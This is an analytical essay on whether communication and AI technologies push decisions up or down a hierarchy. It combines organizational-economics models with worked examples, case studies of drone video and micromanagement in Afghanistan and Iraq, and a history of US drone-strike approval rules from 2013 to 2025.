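Hinote presents this as a new form of mission command, and it does let units keep fighting without waiting for approval. But the algorithms would carry the commander's wishes in much more detail than a written order. He suggests that machines should identify targets and match weapons to them, with people able to veto the result. Subordinates would also need tools to correct a running algorithm when it departs from the commander's intent, because he thinks going back to purely human command would be too slow. A captain out of radio contact would then be working within choices the general had made before the war. The captain's freedom would depend on how much of the algorithm the general had let subordinates change.

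## The case that the direction depends on costs, trust and politics

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* that communication technology centralizes decisions, while information technology decentralizes them. They use ambassadors and nurses as examples. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make even decisions about war and peace, because instructions from home took too long to arrive. Ambassadors today rarely make a major decision, because they can easily ask for instructions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because easier access to knowledge lets them work without instructions.

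If this is right, the cases for centralization and delegation could both be correct, but for different technologies. Several writers on military command argue that trust, careers and political risk determine who makes decisions, and that technology only expands the options.

### Learning the answer or asking for it

Bloom and colleagues start from a model of hierarchy that one of them, Luis Garicano, published in 2000. Workers face both common and rare problems. They can learn to solve a problem, which takes effort, or ask a manager, which uses the manager's time. Teaching every worker about rare problems would be wasteful, so workers learn the common ones and a few managers handle the rest. Alfred Sloan of General Motors described such a job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

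A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the two costs compete. A worker decides a share z of all cases and refers the rest to a manager. Learning costs cz²/2, so each further case is harder to learn than the one before. Referring costs h(1 − z). The total is

cz²/2 + h(1 − z).

The worker should keep learning until the next case costs as much to learn as to refer. That happens when cz = h, so the best share is z = h/c, as long as h is below c. (If h is above c, the worker should learn everything.)

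| | Learning cost c | Referral cost h | Share the worker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Learning gets cheaper | 7.5 | 6 | 80% |
| Referral gets cheaper | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Both get cheaper | 7.5 | 3 | 40% |

In the last row, learning costs fall by a quarter and referral costs by half, and decisions move up the hierarchy. If referral costs fell only to 5, the worker would decide about 67 percent of cases and decisions would move down. The direction depends on which cost falls by the larger proportion.

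Bloom and colleagues derived the same two predictions from a fuller model and found support for them among American and European manufacturers. Their model also shows why an organization chart can miss a change in who makes decisions. Suppose that answering all of a worker's cases would take a quarter of a manager's time. If each worker refers 40 percent of cases, each takes a tenth of the manager's time, so one manager can serve ten workers. If better communication then cuts the quarter to a fifth, and workers respond by referring half their cases, each worker still takes a tenth of the manager's time. The chart still shows one manager and ten workers, but the workers now decide 50 percent of cases instead of 60.

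### Why AI has no fixed direction

AI can make both learning and referral easier, sometimes with the same program. A medical AI program that answers a nurse's questions makes it easier for the nurse to learn. If it also writes a summary that lets a doctor grasp the case in one minute instead of ten, it makes referral easier too. After buying such a program, a hospital could find that its nurses decide more about rashes and less about chest pain.

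AI can also take over some cases entirely. Bloom and colleagues model a machine that does the most routine tasks, so the worker loses the common cases while the manager keeps handling the same rare ones. If a worker decides 60 percent of cases and a manager decides the rest, a machine that takes over the most common 20 percent leaves the worker with 40 percent and the manager still with 40. Whoever sets up the machine now controls the other 20 percent.

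The effect also depends on how capable the AI is. Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's hierarchy and find that an autonomous system about as knowledgeable as ordinary workers takes over routine work, and some people move up into problem-solving. If the system is as knowledgeable as the specialists, it takes over much of the advising, and some specialists move back into routine work. When AI can only advise, which is closer to decision support, the least knowledgeable people tend to benefit most, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The benefit in this model is higher income, which does not necessarily mean that these workers make more of the decisions.

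These calculations leave out the work of checking the AI. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that the AI's errors look like correct answers to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In their model, a company that lets AI do the routine work hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, who can catch the errors and refer fewer cases to senior experts. A company that gives its juniors an AI assistant can instead hire people who know less. At first, more of their cases need an expert, and the company relies on experts less only as the AI improves further.

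So an assistant for people at the bottom of the hierarchy could move decisions up for some years. The simplified calculation leaves out this possibility because it holds the workforce fixed, while a real company can use cheaper learning to save on wages instead of giving its staff more to decide. Similarly, an army that gives its lieutenants better software could either give them more authority or train them less.

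### When people report what suits them

In Garicano's model, the worker describes a case honestly and the manager gives a helpful answer. But people who want different things have reasons to distort what they report. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers a superior who knows less than a subordinate and can either ask for the information and then decide, or delegate the decision. The superior does better by delegating unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the superior's uncertainty.

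A made-up example, loosely based on this model, shows why. A shop's best milk order is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 crates, and only the shop manager knows the number. She always wants 10 crates more than is best for the company, because customers complain to her when the milk runs out. The company's loss is the square of the error in the order, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

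If the manager decides, every order is 10 crates too high and the loss is 100. If head office decides without asking her, its best order is 50 crates, and the loss averages about 833. If head office asks her first, it would trim her figures because it knows she inflates them, so she would inflate them more. At best, she can credibly report only whether the right number is above or below 30, which still leaves an average loss of about 308. Head office therefore does better to let her decide, even though she orders 10 crates too many.

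A forecasting system could reverse this. If it narrows the possible range from 100 crates to 30, head office's own best guess costs about 75 on average, less than the manager's padding, so head office should take the decision back. The same is true for any range below about 35 crates. But the company could also reduce the conflict of interest, for instance by charging the shop for milk it throws away. If the manager then pads her order by only 5 crates, her decisions cost 25, and head office should leave the order to her even with the forecasting system.

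Dessein also found that a superior is typically worse off keeping a veto over the subordinate's choice than delegating fully, unless the conflict between them is extreme. One likely reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto proposes what the superior will approve instead of what fits the case. Aghion and Tirole worried that an intrusive superior would make a subordinate stop looking for information, but here the subordinate has the information and still can't make full use of it. A rule that the shop drafts the order and head office approves it may therefore be worse than either of them deciding alone.

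### Coordination without a headquarters

The need to coordinate is one of the main arguments for central control. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that this argument is weaker than it looks when the people who must coordinate also hold the information.

For example, two divisions of a car company might be deciding how similar to make their engines. Sharing parts saves money, but each division has different customers, and only its manager knows how different they are. Each manager cares more about their own division's profits than the company's. If headquarters decides, both managers expect it to impose a compromise, so each exaggerates how unusual their customers are to pull the compromise toward the design that suits their division. The more the company would save by sharing parts, the less weight headquarters gives their reports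 and the more they exaggerate.

If the two managers decide for themselves, larger savings have the opposite effect. Each loses from a mismatch, so each listens more carefully to the other. Managers in this model still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters wants the whole company to do well and the manager of a rival division does not. But this gap closes as coordination becomes more important. Delegation can therefore be the better choice even when coordination matters a great deal, provided the managers' interests are close enough. When the managers are strongly biased and the need to coordinate is large, headquarters should make the decisions.

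Sloan's General Motors is the main example given of coordination without central control. In 1923 Sloan set up a General Technical Committee in which engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while division managers kept full control of their divisions. The account comes from Sloan's memoir, so it may make the arrangement look better than it was.

The model applies to the two army companies that want the same artillery battery. Each company commander has a reason to overstate the danger, so a headquarters that hears only their requests learns little from them, even if it is supposed to see the whole hill. A headquarters with its own drone over the hill can check their claims. How far AI helps the center therefore depends partly on where its data comes from. Software that reads sales directly from a shop's tills avoids the manager's exaggeration, but software that adds up managers'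 forecasts reproduces it.

Speed also complicates the choice. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), a critique of AI in military command, draws on Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex systems. Perrow thought people close to the trouble should respond when parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, but that a central authority should respond when one failure quickly sets off the next, because there is no time to consult. A system with both features therefore needs local and central control at once, which it can't have. The article treats machine-learning algorithms as an example of systems in which failures spread fast, and war involves many unforeseen interactions, so an army that links its units through AI may have both problems.

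### Trust, careers and political risk

The economic models mostly describe what an organization should do, and leaders often do something else. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) considers people who simply enjoy making decisions. A superior like this may refuse to delegate even when uninformed. Singer's generals, who didn't want to miss the fighting, would be an example. A company can respond by removing a layer of managers, but it then loses their check on subordinates, whose decisions tend to be more biased.

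Lythgoe, who taught officers at the U.S. Army's staff college, argues in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) that Army commanders control too much because they distrust their subordinates, dislike risk, or confuse risk with uncertainty. Commanders who know that a unit will probably run into a counterattack have good reason to stop it at a certain line. When they don't know what lies ahead, they should give the unit more freedom, because the people in front will find out first, but many instinctively tighten their controls instead.

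Lythgoe's argument differs from Dessein's on the effect of better information. In Dessein's model, a superior delegates when uncertain and takes decisions back as information improves. Lythgoe's nervous commander keeps control while information is poor and might delegate once it improves. McChrystal's account of Iraq fits Lythgoe's pattern, though McChrystal was hardly a typical commander. If the commander's problem is distrust, better information may not help at all. Lythgoe thinks extra controls can't make up for missing trust.

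His evidence that Army leaders avoid risk is indirect, because it comes from personality tests taken at a college rather than from decisions in battle. Officers chosen for the Army War College score lower than the general population on openness to experience, a personality trait, and those chosen for brigade command score lower still. If openness affects how people command, the Army's promotion system is selecting leaders who will hold on to decisions, and it will go on doing so whatever software the Army buys.

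Lythgoe mainly argues against the opposite mistake, delegating as much as possible everywhere. In the 1956 Suez war, Israeli brigades operated almost independently, with little more than a mission and their commander's intent. Their results were mixed. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The Israelis concluded that the brigades had too much freedom. In 1967, division commanders made sure that brigades supported one another, with great success.

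Even then, the degree of control varied. Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the Sinai coast until little remained of the original plan, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position at Umm-Qatef. Both succeeded, but Israel had also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning, so its command system was not the only reason. Israeli commanders centralized because of what they thought had gone wrong in the previous war, and new technology plays no part in Lythgoe's account of the change.

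Lythgoe relies for both wars on *Command in War*, Martin van Creveld's history from the 1980s. Van Creveld argued that an army short of information can either gather and process more of it or organize itself to need less, for example by dividing a task among units that can each act alone. He thought the second way had usually worked better. Lythgoe also cites him to support the judgment that using technology to give higher commanders a better picture has largely been fruitless, and sometimes harmful, because lower commanders must keep supplying headquarters with reports. AI could break this pattern if it collected the data without taking up anyone's time. Armies could still organize themselves to need less information, but a general who has paid for a live picture of the whole front may not want to consider that option.

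Lythgoe doesn't think a shared purpose can replace coordination for long, either. The commander's intent rests on a guess about how the battle will go, and units become less coordinated as events depart from that guess. He wants commanders to coordinate their units, let them use their initiative, hear their reports, and then coordinate them again. Frequent updates from software could shorten each round, but the commander would still decide whether units got any freedom between rounds.

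Jon Lindsay argues more broadly in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) that technology does not determine results by itself. In Lindsay's account, an information system helps a military when the way people organize around it suits the problem they face, so the same system can help one unit and hinder another.

In *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*, published in The Strategy Bridge, U.S. Army officer Ryan Orsini applies a similar idea to mission command. Orsini draws on the military scholar Eitan Shamir, who described a gap between the command style an army writes into its doctrine and the one it practices. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the U.S. Army spread its units out as mission command would suggest, but it centralized command in pursuit of near-perfect information. Tight budgets also led it to centralize the planning of training in the 1990s and 2010s.

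Orsini's explanation is that soldiers judge an institution by what it does. If the Army's chief of staff calls for less micromanagement while detailed orders keep arriving, soldiers stop believing that anyone will let them use their initiative. Orsini also sees a reason for control other than habit. A small unit may exploit an opening correctly, as far as it can tell, and still damage the wider campaign. This risk is greatest where communication is poor and political leaders can't tolerate a mistake. A government in that position will want strikes approved at a high level even if the captains are excellent.

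One weakness of the institutional view is that trust and culture are hard to measure in advance, so they can be used to explain almost any outcome afterwards. The history of ambassadors also counts against the idea that technology permits changes in control but doesn't cause them. Governments with very different politics all seem to have reined in their ambassadors once messages home became quick and cheap, which suggests that a large enough fall in costs can override local habits. A better test would compare organizations that adopt similar software but differ in how far superiors trust their subordinates, such as armies with a centralized command culture like Russia's and armies that teach mission command. The institutional view predicts that they will move in different directions, or that each will become more like what it already was.

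### Whose judgment?

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) give a reason to expect people to matter more as AI spreads. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out which action best serves one's goals and values, according to Georgia Tech's account of their work. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, so people use more of it, and the good data and clear judgment it requires become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that both may be lacking in war.

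A hypothetical strike shows how the pieces fit. Software estimates the probability p that a building is a weapons store and not a home. Destroying a real store is worth V, and hitting a home does harm H. Leaving everything else aside, an attack is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)H, or

p > H/(V + H).

If hitting a home is four times as bad as destroying a store is good, the threshold for attacking is 80 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. If the software's estimate is 85 percent, it exceeds the first threshold but not the second, so even with a perfectly accurate estimate, the decision to attack depends on how someone weighs H against V.

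Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this weighing becomes more important, but their argument doesn't settle who should do it. A captain could do it for each building, or a general could do it once, have the threshold built into the software, and leave captains to approve the strikes that pass. Both arrangements keep a human in charge of judgment, but in the second, a captain may approve every strike in a campaign without ever deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

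The kind of judgment involved partly indicates which arrangement to expect. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* argues that automation generally helps when information is good and the judgments are precise and fairly predictable. Those are also the judgments a headquarters can most easily write down in advance, so the decisions AI handles best are the easiest to centralize through rules. When the right judgment depends on details nobody foresaw, a general can't write it down in advance and has to either leave it to the captain or ask to see each case.

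Park applies to AI an older argument from the economics of contracts that, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand, control belongs to whoever has the right to decide the unlisted ones. Suppose the weapons store is under a clinic, and the software has no entry for that. A captain who may depart from the threshold still has a real decision to make, but if only headquarters can change the setting, the captain has to call and wait.

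## Do commanders who can see more intervene more?

Between 1999 and about 2012, American generals gained live drone video of battles and digital maps showing where their own units were. If seeing a battle tempts leaders to take over their subordinates' decisions, the wars of that period should offer evidence of it, and perhaps also of whether the decisions got better or worse.

At least one general took over without needing a live picture. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, General Wesley Clark, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, bypassed the admiral and the air commander below him. According to *From Fog to Friction* (Snodgrass 2012), he decided himself how to divide up the air effort and which weapons to use on which targets. Clark admitted he did this largely because he thought he would have to answer for the result. That kind of control requires only a target list. A case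 of interference is therefore evidence that visibility causes intervention only if the commander would have stayed out without the live picture.

### Operation Anaconda

Operation Anaconda, which began in March 2002, was the largest combat operation of the American war in Afghanistan up to that point (Geibel 2002, *Operation Anaconda, Shah-i-Khot Valley, Afghanistan, 2-10 March 2002*). Major General Franklin Hagenbeck of the 10th Mountain Division planned to trap Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in a valley. Afghan and American forces would push in from the west while American infantry blocked the eastern exits. But the enemy stood and fought, the Afghan force withdrew, and only part of the infantry landed on the first day.

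Command centers around the world watched a long American ground battle live for the first time, through video from Predator drones. Soldiers who took part said the video gave them little useful information and encouraged higher staffs to micromanage, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002).

Singer reports that Hagenbeck called the effect "disruptive". Officers from Tampa to the Pentagon felt that they could now get involved. Staffs at higher levels called his staff to ask for information and make suggestions, and some wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings. Only the suggestions were attempts to influence a decision. The requests for information took up the time of people who were trying to run a battle, but they did not reduce Hagenbeck's authority.

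Major Louis Bello, the division's fire-support coordinator, thought the video also distracted the commanders who watched it. He said they concentrated on what the drone showed them when events elsewhere were often more important.

Hagenbeck's criticisms of the Air Force over the battle, published that fall, caused tension between the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Echoes of Anaconda* (2005). But he had complained about the callers months earlier, and he had little to gain by inventing them.

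Video may not have been the main reason they called. In a thesis that Inside the Pentagon reported on, Davis blames the Defense Department for failing to set up proper command relationships before the battle. Davis also questions the decision of General Tommy Franks, the head of U.S. Central Command, to run the war from Tampa, 7,000 miles and ten time zones away. If nobody is sure who is in charge, several headquarters will call whether or not they have video.

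Some important decisions moved down the chain of command in the same battle, even though generals all over the world could have been watching. After a rough start, ground troops learned to pin enemy fighters in place so that aircraft could bomb them. According to Defense and the National Interest, Hagenbeck said this was worked out over two or three days by people in the air and on the ground, "not by guys like me sitting up in some headquarters".

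### The rescue on Takur Ghar

*Pitfalls Of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs one unusually well-documented episode of the battle from headquarters logs, recorded video, forensic evidence and interviews with most of the participants.

In the early hours of March 4, a helicopter tried to land a reconnaissance team on Takur Ghar, a 10,000-foot mountain above the valley. Al-Qaeda fighters on the peak opened fire, and Neil Roberts, a Navy SEAL, fell out as the damaged helicopter escaped. The officer in charge of the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. He had no video, but he was in radio contact with the key units and understood almost at once what had happened.

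His superior, who commanded a special operations task force, believed his own staff in Oman could see the battle better because they had a Predator feed. He told the officer to hand them control of the rescue, although they were more than a thousand miles away. The task force commander later conceded that he had decided this mainly because his staff had access to the video. Milani has little doubt that the officer near the mountain would have stayed in charge without it. This is strong evidence that seeing more can move a decision up the chain of command.

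It is harder to say how much harm the move did. The staff in Oman sent two helicopters of Rangers (elite light infantry) and ordered them to land away from the peak. The order went over unreliable, overloaded satellite radio, and the Rangers either misunderstood it or never received it. The first helicopter flew to the spot where al-Qaeda fighters had already hit two others, and they shot it down. Five of the seven Americans who died in the battle had been on board.

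Milani argues that the officer near the mountain would have insisted on a different landing place and could have told the pilots directly, over a more reliable short-range radio. The task force commander later concluded that it would probably have been better to leave the officer in control.

But the staff in Oman had chosen the right landing place. The problem was the radio link, so the episode is stronger evidence against moving control to somewhere with poor communications than against the judgment of distant officers. People on the spot also made damaging choices. The reconnaissance team had flown straight to the peak it planned to watch from, which broke a basic rule of reconnaissance.

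The video also helped at least once. After watching the first helicopter go down, the staff realized that the second needed clearer instructions. The second helicopter landed its ten Rangers about 800 meters from the peak and more than 2,000 feet below it, and they climbed for over two hours to join the survivors. Milani mentions the video's role in this only in an endnote.

### Seeing what they expected to see

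Commanders watching live video during Operation Anaconda mistook al-Qaeda fighters for Americans. Viewers made a similar mistake about Takur Ghar, and Milani shows how long that mistake lasted.

Officers watching the feed were sure that an enemy soldier on the screen was Roberts, who had already died elsewhere. They saw the soldier crawl alone toward the enemy bunkers, start a firefight and fall. The Americans found his body in trousers taken from Roberts's rucksack. Roberts's deputy commander told the mistaken story at a memorial service attended by more than a thousand people, and the belief lasted almost a month. Hagenbeck thought he had seen three fighters capture and execute Roberts on the live feed.

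Milani compares the picture to 20/200 eyesight, which counts as legal blindness in the United States. But he thinks a sharper image would not have settled what was happening, because viewers saw what they hoped to see.

He also could not explain in 2003 who had been shooting back at the enemy soldier from one of the bunkers. In 2015 he added a note accepting new evidence from the autopsy and from body heat visible in the video. It suggested that John Chapman, an airman whose team had left him for dead, had probably survived and fought on alone. Investigators needed 13 years to learn that much from the recording, while a general who wants to intervene has a few minutes.

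Other users found the drones more valuable. The U.S. Army's *Army Central Command Combined Arms Assessment Team Initial Impressions Report* ranks them among the most important means of collecting information in Afghanistan, because they gave commanders and intelligence staffs a live view. This is consistent with the soldiers' complaint, since a feed that is very useful to an analyst looking for trucks on a road can be of little use to a platoon under fire.

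### Franks's strike and Franks's map

From his headquarters in Tampa, Franks spent hours watching live Predator video of insurgents in a sport-utility vehicle in Afghanistan, then personally arranged for two Navy or Marine F/A-18 jets to attack it with 500-pound bombs. Snodgrass takes this account from Franks's memoir. Whether a lower-ranking officer could have approved the strike depended on the rules in force at the time, but choosing bombs for one vehicle did not require a theater commander.

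During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a digital map called the Blue Force Tracker showed Franks the positions of American units and the Iraqi units facing them. Early in the campaign he saw no Iraqi units near parts of V Corps, the Army's main force, and concluded that those parts were neither moving nor fighting. He sought out the commander of his land forces and furiously reprimanded him. Singer, drawing on Gordon and Trainor's history of the invasion, *Cobra II*, writes that the units were in one of the hardest battles of the campaign. They were fighting the Saddam Fedayeen, a paramilitary force whose teams were too small to have their own symbols on the map.

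The tracker was good at showing American vehicles, because they reported their own positions automatically, but enemy positions appeared only if someone plotted them. An empty patch on the map could therefore mean that no enemy was there or that nobody had plotted one. A general looking at both kinds of symbol on one screen could easily trust them equally. Still, Singer describes no order that followed from the mistake. The incident shows a general misjudging a battle from far away and putting pressure on a subordinate, but not taking over the subordinate's decisions.

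Snodgrass suggests why Franks might have behaved differently in the two cases. He thinks senior officers were tempted to take tactical control in the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because those wars were fairly slow, stayed in one area and were politically sensitive. A general can follow one vehicle for hours when little else is going on, but he has to leave most of the fighting to others during a three-week advance on Baghdad. If this is right, how often generals intervene depends heavily on how much spare time they have, though two stories about one man are weak evidence.

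### What officers remembered

Much of the remaining evidence comes from officers who resented the interference. A battalion commander in Iraq told Singer that four generals had directed where he positioned his units during a single battle. A brigadier general watching Predator video in Baghdad radioed a special operations captain who was hunting an insurgent who had escaped from a raid. The general, who was four levels above the captain, gave orders for individual soldiers. Another officer described being told which roads to take in Afghanistan by people hundreds of miles away.

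There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, but they leave out the outcome. Singer doesn't say whether the insurgent was caught. A drone may have shown the general where the insurgent was running while walls blocked the captain's view, in which case the general's orders could have helped, even if the captain hated getting them.

Visibility may also not explain the intervention in all of his cases. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received conflicting orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to only patrol within five miles of his base. He seized the town. The commanders could have sent these orders by telegraph, without being able to see the battlefield.

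In an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Major Tommy Sowers, a Special Forces officer, describes watching a general use drone video to direct air and ground forces against a target 20 miles away. The general was in Baghdad's command center in the summer of 2006, surrounded by plasma screens and a staff of dozens. He told the forces to follow the second truck and to go for the house in the center of the compound.

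Sowers calls this "nanomanagement". A micromanager closely controls immediate subordinates, while a nanomanager can watch and control anyone down to the lowest level of the organization. Like Singer, he attributes it partly to fear of blame and partly to generals' wish to get back to the fighting. He also attributes it to uncertainty. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that organizations move decisions up the hierarchy when they can't easily observe effort and results, and progress against insurgents is very hard to measure. Lythgoe's nervous commander reacts the same way.

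The Baghdad scene is harder to interpret because the general may already have had the authority to decide whether to attack. He kept asking his legal officer, "Do you see hostile intent?", apparently to check whether the rules allowed an attack. If those rules reserved the decision for someone of his rank, the video only let him use his existing authority in more detail.

The accounts also repeat the same few incidents. Snodgrass retells two of Singer's cases, though his version of the 12-star battle leaves out one of the four generals. Singer took Hagenbeck's remarks from the same *Washington Post* report that Techdirt quotes.

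### Studies of networked units

The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which promoted network-centric warfare, paid for several case studies of networked forces. One of them, *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* by Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues, examined V Corps, the same corps that Franks thought was partly idle, and its lead division during the 2003 invasion. The researchers conducted more than 50 interviews, averaging two hours each, and invited 1,875 officers to fill in a survey, of whom 539 (29 percent) did.

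Cammons and colleagues concluded that the new sensors, communications and information systems made the force more effective, letting it move faster, fire more precisely and spread out more widely. The division commander handled four separate brigade battles at once, against different enemies, while on the move. Cammons and colleagues also found that better awareness of the situation made officers more willing to take risks, whereas Sowers had argued that persistent monitoring makes subordinates take fewer. Both could be right, because knowing more about the battlefield feels different from being watched by a superior.

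Two of their findings help explain Franks's mistake. Commanders still had to run into the enemy to learn much about them, and officers at every level still relied mainly on voice radio to understand what was going on. Franks would have learned what his map didn't show if he had called V Corps.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Most of the officers invited did not reply, and those who did were judging a campaign they had just won. General William Wallace, who commanded V Corps in the invasion, was interviewed for the study and also peer-reviewed it. Cammons and colleagues caution that the force crossed open ground against a weak enemy that never tried to disrupt its network.

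They also warn that higher commanders "must not yield to the temptation to direct minor actions", because doing so could waste the benefits of the network. This is advice to future commanders and isn't evidence of how many gave in to the temptation in 2003.

Government Executive's *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications* (2007) describes how RAND, a research organization that works for the U.S. military, compared two attempts to recover downed helicopters. One was the disastrous battle in Mogadishu in 1993. In the other, at Tal Afar in Iraq, a unit in Stryker armored vehicles drove off the attackers, recovered the wreckage and returned to base in less than three hours. RAND concluded that digital networks and satellite voice links contributed directly to the success at Tal Afar. Commanders made decisions faster, coordinated several units and could talk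 to the aircraft overhead.

The Americans at Tal Afar also faced a smaller enemy force and had armor, while most of those in Mogadishu were in unarmored trucks. RAND's analysts partly accounted for the difference in numbers by arguing that the slow American response in Mogadishu gave more fighters time to gather, so a faster network might have kept the enemy force small there too. Two battles are too few to separate these causes.

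The equipment did not always work as well as the Tal Afar result suggests. An Army report on the first Stryker brigade in Iraq found that its command systems were slow, overheated and had trouble exchanging data with other systems, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005).

Garstka, who helped develop network-centric warfare, told AFCEA that the case studies show networked forces consistently outfighting others. Another of these studies, *US/UK Coalition Combat Operations during Operation Iraqi Freedom*, describes how American and British ground forces used the Blue Force Tracker to improve their operations. Even if Garstka is right, the studies are mainly about how well networked forces fight. A division could fight better because its captains have more freedom or because its general has more control, and the battlefield result would look the same.

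### Counting the raids nobody talks about

The interviews don't show how common interference was, because captains whom generals left alone had none to report. They also don't show whether interference usually did harm, because the outcome may have affected which stories people told.

Suppose generals watch 1,000 raids and intervene in 40, improving 20 and spoiling 20. A captain is much more likely to complain about a general who ruined a raid than to credit one who rescued it. If officers later describe 15 of the spoiled raids to a researcher but only two of the improved ones, the researcher will conclude that interference nearly always makes things worse, even though it did so only half the time.

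Generals' own accounts are biased the other way, toward interventions that went well. Franks described his air strike in a memoir, and the four-star general who chose the size of a bomb told Singer about it without being asked. Neither seems likely to have told a story about a strike he got wrong.

A fair test would therefore begin with a complete list of operations. For each one, researchers would record which headquarters had a working feed and who had the right to make each decision under the rules in force. They would log every message from above and separate orders from suggestions and questions, since Hagenbeck's staff received many messages that weren't orders. They would also need to know what the officer on the spot already intended to do when the general spoke, because an order to block the north road has no effect if the captain was about to block it anyway.

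Comparing raids with and without drone video can overstate the video's effect, because armies send scarce drones to their most important raids, which generals would supervise closely anyway. A better comparison would be between raids that had a feed and similar ones that lost it by chance, because of cloud or engine trouble. In exercises, an army could cut the feed to senior headquarters at random.

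Comparing raids with and without video would take a feasible number of raids. If generals intervene in 4 percent of raids without video and 8 percent with it, researchers would need about 550 raids of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. McChrystal's task force was carrying out about 300 raids a month in 2006, so it could have supplied all 1,100 in under four months if half of them had no video. It would have taken longer if video feeds rarely failed.

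Finding out whether intervention helps is harder. Generals tend to step in when a raid is already going badly, so raids with interventions will turn out worse on average even if every order was a good one. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all the raids that had a feed with all those that lost it by chance, whether or not a general intervened. If the raids with a feed caught more of their targets and killed fewer civilians, letting generals watch was worthwhile overall, even counting their interference. A feed can also help the captain directly, so the best test would switch off only the general's screen and leave the captain's on.

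## Who may approve a drone strike

Between 2013 and 2025, the rank needed to approve a strike rose and fell several times, although American headquarters had live drone video throughout. If video alone determined who decides, the required rank should have stayed about the same. The changes therefore help separate the effect of technology from the effect of policy.

The target engagement authority, the person who may approve a given strike, is usually a task force commander or someone the commander has chosen. Justin McIntosh, who served under such a commander, describes the approval process on ChinaTalk's podcast *Second Breakfast*. The strike team tells the commander whom it wants to hit, how long it has watched him, what his phone signals show, how many men, women and children are nearby, and how it will limit the damage. The commander approves, refuses or asks questions, and may add restrictions,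 such as on whether the crew can fire a second time. A military lawyer advises the commander but has no veto, according to *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (Huntley, 2022). Huntley did this job for special operations forces between 2006 and 2016.

McIntosh's commander once refused to bomb a mosque where dozens of men were moving weapons. The team had counted at least 60 people there, and allied Kurdish forces were due to arrive the next day. The junior officers who wanted the strike could see the weapons as well as he could, but he was thinking about who would hold the area afterwards. A Defense Department manual quoted by The Cipher Brief defends senior approval on similar grounds, stating that senior commanders are likely to understand the wider campaign better and that they have more resources for extra precautions.

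### Deliberate, dynamic and self-defense strikes

A deliberate strike hits a target that planners knew about in advance. Analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers may study it for weeks or months. A dynamic strike hits a target that turns up during operations, such as a militant driving along an open road, and the team may have only minutes. The vast majority of American targeting over the past two decades was dynamic, according to Huntley.

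Self-defense can justify a dynamic strike when someone attacks American forces or shows a clear intent to. Such a strike often needs no formal estimate of civilian harm, though the laws of war still apply. The highest-ranking person on the ground may also get the authority to order a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval. The president or the Secretary of Defense can extend this justification to the defense of allied forces, and commanders can then pass the authority down.

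These exceptions make sense when soldiers are under fire, but they mean that calling a strike self-defense can lower the rank needed to approve it.

### The rules outside war zones

US presidents wrote special rules for strikes outside active war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. In 2011 and 2012, a strike in either country needed seven approvals, including the president's, according to a leaked study described by CBS News.

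The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), issued under President Obama, required the president to approve a plan for each campaign. The head of the agency that wanted to kill a particular person could then approve that target if the other senior officials all agreed and the president knew about it. The agency head could not delegate this decision. If the officials disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided.

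The first Trump administration replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles" for a whole campaign or a limited operation, and each proposal had to state the lowest level at which strikes could be approved. The president still had to approve any proposal against a new terrorist group, and proposals in some other cases. After that, officials as low as the principles allowed could approve strikes.

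In October 2022 President Biden moved the choice of targets back to the White House, as Associated Press' *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use* (2022) reported. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved each country's plan, each named target and any exceptions.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that again moved the authority to approve strikes down the chain of command. High-ranking officers could strike officially designated terrorists without White House approval, according to *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (Ceder, 2025).

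Even the stricter rules left the timing of most strikes to people below the president. Under the 2013 rules, he seems to have taken part in deciding on an actual strike only when officials disagreed about it, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). He mainly approved the plan for each campaign and ruled on named targets when officials disagreed or the target was an American. He could do this from a file and a meeting, without a live video feed. The standard for protecting civilians changed less than the level of approval required. The 2013, 2017 and 2022 rules all required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though all allowed exceptions.

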